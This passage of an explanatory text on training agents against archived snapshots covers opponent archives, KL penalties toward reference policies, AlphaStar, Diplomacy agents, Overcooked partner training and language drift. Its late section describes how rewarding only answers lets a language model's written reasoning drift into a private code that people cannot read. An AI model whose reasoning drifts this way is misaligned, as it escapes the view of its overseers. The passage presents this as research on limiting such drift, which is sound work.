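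A developer can also look for this problem before any new attack appears. The developer groups the archive's exploiters by strategy, trains a copy of the agent without one group, and then tests the copy against that group. If the copy loses badly, protection probably does not extend much beyond the strategies in the archive. If it wins, the result is encouraging only for strategies that differ from the rest about as much as the omitted group does.

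## Traits and conventions that archived opponents do not preserve

Suppose two chess agents play identically except in hopeless positions, where one usually resigns and the other usually plays on until checkmate. If their opponents always win from those positions, the two agents get the same results.

| | Wins against snapshot 1 | Wins against snapshot 2 | Wins against snapshot 3 | Hopeless games resigned |
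|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 90% | 75% | 55% | 90% |
| **Agent B** | 90% | 75% | 55% | 10% |

Training against an archive rewards an agent for beating its ancestors, whether or not it resembles them. A new agent therefore has no incentive to resign as readily as agent A, even if all three snapshots do. The archive can even discourage resigning. If the snapshots fail to win one in 100 games from a winning position, an agent that plays on scores slightly better against each of them, so training favours playing on.

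Archived opponents do not preserve an agent's aims either. An agent that tries to win and an agent that tries to capture as many pieces as possible could have similar records against every archived snapshot, if capturing pieces is a good way to beat those snapshots. The two agents might behave very differently under other rules.

As stated earlier, a population that changes by selection keeps a skill when e × r × b > c, where b is the skill's benefit against opponents that call for it and c is the disadvantage of keeping it. A trait that never affects the score has a b of zero, so selection removes it if c is above zero, however large the archive's share of matches. If c is also zero, the trait's survival depends on chance. Without mutation, a trait that 30% of agents have has a 30% chance of eventually spreading to all of them, and otherwise dies out.

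Win rates cannot reveal such changes, but a developer can show two snapshots the same stored positions and compare how likely each is to choose each action. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses one such measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, to quantify how varied a group of agents is. The divergence is the entropy of the agents' average policy minus the average entropy of their separate policies, where entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. For two agents, it ranges from 0 to 1 bit. Agents A and B score 0.53 bits in hopeless positions and 0 everywhere else. If one stored position in 100 is hopeless, their average divergence is only about 0.005 bits, so the developer should also look at the positions where the divergence is largest.

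### Rewarding resemblance

To keep a trait that the game doesn't score, the developer has to reward resemblance itself. The usual method is to choose a frozen reference policy τ and train the agent's policy π to maximize

average reward − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)), summed over every action a.

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. The setting λ controls how much it counts. For a single decision in which action a earns Q(a) on average, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

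τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ).

If all actions have the same expected reward, the agent copies the reference's probabilities exactly. If the rewards differ, a smaller λ makes the agent depart further from the reference. Suppose the reference resigns 90% of nearly hopeless games, and playing on would win one in 100 of them. The agent resigns 89% of these games with λ at 0.1, 77% with λ at 0.01, and almost none with λ at 0.001.

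### What human games added to AlphaStar

AlphaStar's reference was the imitation agent that every agent in the league started from. Vinyals and colleagues penalized agents for departing from the imitation agent's action probabilities, and sometimes rewarded main agents for following a strategy drawn from a human game. This reward depended on how closely the agent matched the first 20 units and buildings in the human player's build order, or everything the player had built. The next table shows the results of adding the human starting point, the penalty and the reward one at a time, in the simplified setting of the other short experiments.

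| Use of human games | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation agent with no further training | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation agent | 1020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1400 |
| The same, with the penalty and human strategies | 1540 |

The archive did not make the penalty unnecessary. All four versions that used reinforcement learning played half of their games against past versions, and adding the penalty still raised the rating by 380 points, enough to win about 90% of games against the version without it. Starting from the imitation agent raised the rating by 871 points over training without human games, but nearly all of that gain came from the imitation itself. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the imitation agent's rating, enough to win about 62% of games against it.

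These figures measure strength, not similarity to human play, so an agent could gain Elo points while playing less like a person. Vinyals and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep agents exploring a wide range of useful strategies. The mix of units the agents built kept changing throughout the full league, so the penalty and the archive together did not keep their style constant. Vinyals and colleagues regard this change as strategic progress.

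### Staying close to human play in Diplomacy

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured both how strong agents were and how closely their play resembled that of humans in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, and each needs help from rivals to get far. Players cannot talk in the no-press version, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves, and an agent that doesn't know how people usually do this will struggle to find allies.

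The agent Diplodocus plans each turn with a KL penalty, weighted by λ, towards a policy that imitates people. To allow for differences in how closely the other players follow this policy, it samples λ from a range of values when predicting their moves. It chooses its own move with a low λ, which lets it depart further from human habits than it predicts the others will. Of the two versions, Diplodocus-High trained with a stronger minimum penalty than Diplodocus-Low.

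The comparison included DORA, which learned by self-play from random weights, and DNVI, which learned by self-play starting from the imitation policy. A third agent, BRBot, trained with no penalty on its own moves in games where the imitation policy controlled all six other players. Each game in the tournament with people had one agent and six humans, who did not know which player was the agent. An average player scores about 14%.

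| Agent | Score against a mix of programs | Score against people | Elo rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DNVI | 15% | – | – |
| DORA | 13% | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Fifty tournament games per agent are too few to distinguish the performance of Diplodocus from that of BRBot or the best humans. The games between programs are enough to distinguish Diplodocus from BRBot, since their errors are only about one percentage point. Three expert players reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and all three picked one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

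Bakhtin and colleagues measured each agent's resemblance to human players by testing how often its most likely move matched the human's in about 630 games held out of training. DORA and DNVI moved away from human play as training went on, even though DNVI had started from human play. Diplodocus-High became much stronger and still predicted human moves well. These results are better evidence than AlphaStar's that a penalty can preserve a style, and they confirm that starting from human play does not preserve it.

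### Conventions between partners

In a two-player zero-sum game, it doesn't matter which equilibrium an agent has learned, because neither player loses anything if their strategies come from different equilibria. Cooperative games lack this property. When two people meet in a corridor, both can keep left or both can keep right, but they will bump into each other if they have learned different conventions.

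Fictitious play can fail in games that are not zero-sum, as Shapley's example showed, but archived agents can still hold a convention such as keeping left in place, because the learner scores by matching them. Suppose a pair scores 1 for choosing the same side and 0 otherwise, and a fifth of the learner's games are with archived partners that keep left. If a share p of its current partners also keep left, then the learner averages 0.2 + 0.8p by keeping left and 0.8(1 − p) by keeping right. Left is the better choice when p is above 37.5%, compared with 50% without the archive. The archive protects only conventions that affect the score, so a habit such as nodding while passing can still change freely, as in the chess example.

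Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used snapshots as partners for a different purpose, to produce an agent that can work with strangers. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play and keep three snapshots of each: one from before training, one from when it reached half its final score, and one from the end.
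2. Freeze all the snapshots and train a new agent with partners drawn from them at random.

Separate runs can settle on different conventions, and snapshots from different stages of training have different levels of skill. These partners are frozen, so the new agent has to adapt to all of them.

The test was a simulation based on the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and both score whenever either delivers a soup. The next table shows average deliveries per episode with partners that the agent had not trained with. The imitation partner was trained on games played by humans.

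| Partner | All snapshots in training | Final snapshots only | Final snapshots only, with varied network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Removing the earlier snapshots cut deliveries with the imitation partner by more than half. In a study with 114 people, agents trained with all the snapshots again delivered more than those trained with only the final ones. They also delivered more than agents trained by self-play, together as a population, or with a model of human players. Participants preferred them to every alternative.

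In kitchens with two cooking pots, people used both about equally. The Fictitious Co-Play agents also did this, although nobody had rewarded it directly, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. Variety among partners probably explains the difference, since an agent that keeps to one pot will often get in its partner's way. The Fictitious Co-Play agents did not copy any particular ancestor. Strouse and colleagues caution that their method does not guarantee behaviour that matches the preferences or welfare of an agent's partners.

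### Later work on partners

Researchers still build partner archives in this way. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies*, for example, keeps three snapshots from each of 12 agents. However, researchers on other projects have found limits to the method.

 *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) uses them in harder kitchens, where orders expire and food can burn.

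An agent trained with archived partners may learn a fixed role. *PopGen* (2026) reports that a Fictitious Co-Play agent kept to plating soup and did little when its partner had already taken that job. An agent trained by the paper's own method switched to filling the pots, adding about five onions per episode. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) replaces the stored partners with a model that generates new ones. This improved results with real people, but the model could not supply strategies missing from its data. For example, the generated partners did not use tomatoes when none of the original partners had used them.

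An archive of partners trained in one setting may also fail to prepare an agent for others. Zhang and colleagues found that Fictitious Co-Play agents trained in one kitchen failed in 100 new ones. Their own method trains six partners across many computer-generated kitchens, keeps early, middle and late snapshots of each, and trains the final agent with these partners in equally varied kitchens. The agent also learns to predict what will happen next, which requires it to anticipate its partner. In games with 73 people in two kitchens it had never trained in, the agent scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play and four other methods. Performance fell clearly without the prediction task, so the stored partners account for only part of the result.

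### When language drifts

Language is a convention that agents can change without losing any reward. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) studied this with one agent that translates French into English and another that translates the English into German. Both had learned from human translations, but further training rewarded them only for the German output. The agents can therefore turn the English into a private code, as in an earlier experiment where "an old teaching" came to mean "an old man".

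Seeded iterated learning starts with a student, the pair of agents trained on human translations, and repeats four steps:

1. Copy the student to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher on the task for a short time.
3. Have the teacher translate French sentences into English, and train the student's first agent to imitate the results for a limited number of steps.
4. Train the student's second agent to understand the new English.

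The limit in step 3 matters because a student with little time to learn tends to pick up regular patterns and miss the teacher's oddities. The next table shows changes in BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one.

| Training | Change in German | Change in English |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for German, with the first agent frozen | +5.3 | 0 |
| Reward for German, with both agents learning | +11.3 | −10.2 |
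| Seeded iterated learning | +12.6 | about 0 |

Freezing the first agent preserved the English but lost more than half of the improvement in German. Another method, supervised self-play, keeps training on the original human translations alongside the task. Weighting those translations heavily enough stopped the drift, but German then scored 0.9 to 3.6 points lower than with seeded iterated learning.

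In seeded iterated learning, each student imitates a teacher that has already changed slightly, rather than a fixed ancestor, so small changes could build up. When Lu and colleagues stopped the procedure partway and continued with ordinary training, the English began to deteriorate at once. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), Lu, Singhal and colleagues found that the method's models also predicted human text less well, while supervised self-play could collapse late in training. They combined the two methods, which keeps the original human data as a fixed reference.

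Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, examine the same problem in language models that reason in writing before they answer. They prove that if training rewards only the final answer, the reasoning can move arbitrarily far from human language without any loss of reward. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of texts limits this drift. An archive of opponents would not rule out the drift if the score still depended only on answers, because a model could beat an older one that reasons in plain English without using plain English itself. A developer could instead have an old checkpoint read the reasoning and reward the model when the checkpoint reaches the right answer from it. The checkpoint would then be a partner, and the reasoning would have to stay readable to it.

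Sullivan and Koller also prove that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. How strongly this counts against reference penalties depends on how they define drift. A model earns the highest reward by always giving the most likely answer, and their measure counts that certainty as infinitely far from human language, even if every sentence is readable. They argue that if the answers change while the reasoning stays the same, the reasoning has changed its meaning. They also acknowledge that the theorem does not show how much a practical limit would lower the reward.

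### Opponent, partner or reference

A developer can use the same snapshot in any of these three ways, with different results.

| Use of the snapshot | What the new agent keeps | Main cost | If the snapshot has a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | The ability to beat it | A share of the training games | The agent may learn to rely on the fault |
| Partner | The ability to work with it, including any shared conventions | A share of the training games, and extra runs if partners must vary | The agent learns to work around the fault or to go along with it |
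| Reference | Similar choices in similar situations | Running the reference alongside the agent, and possibly some strength | The agent tends to copy the fault |

BRBot shows the risk of training against a faulty opponent. It trained against an imitation policy that makes blunders people rarely make, and Bakhtin and colleagues believe that Diplodocus did better partly because it expected fewer of them. A faulty snapshot can be useful as a training partner. Strouse and colleagues' agents delivered 8.6 soups per episode with an untrained partner because they had learned to manage without much help. But if a partner has a harmful aim that happens to increase the shared reward, the agent learns to assist with it.

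A new agent is more likely to keep a fault of its reference if the fault doesn't affect winning. Suppose the reference makes a certain blunder 10% of the time, and the blunder lowers the chance of winning by 20 percentage points. With the penalty weight λ at 0.1, the new agent makes the blunder only 1.5% of the time. If the blunder had no effect on winning, the new agent would still make it 10% of the time, whatever the value of λ. The penalty preserves good and bad traits equally when they don't affect winning, so a developer needs to examine a reference's behaviour as well as its win rate before holding later agents to it.

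An ancestor used as a reference must also produce sensible actions in the situations the new agent meets. If later agents reach positions that the ancestor never encountered, the ancestor's action probabilities there may be close to arbitrary, and staying near them preserves nothing the developer wanted to keep.
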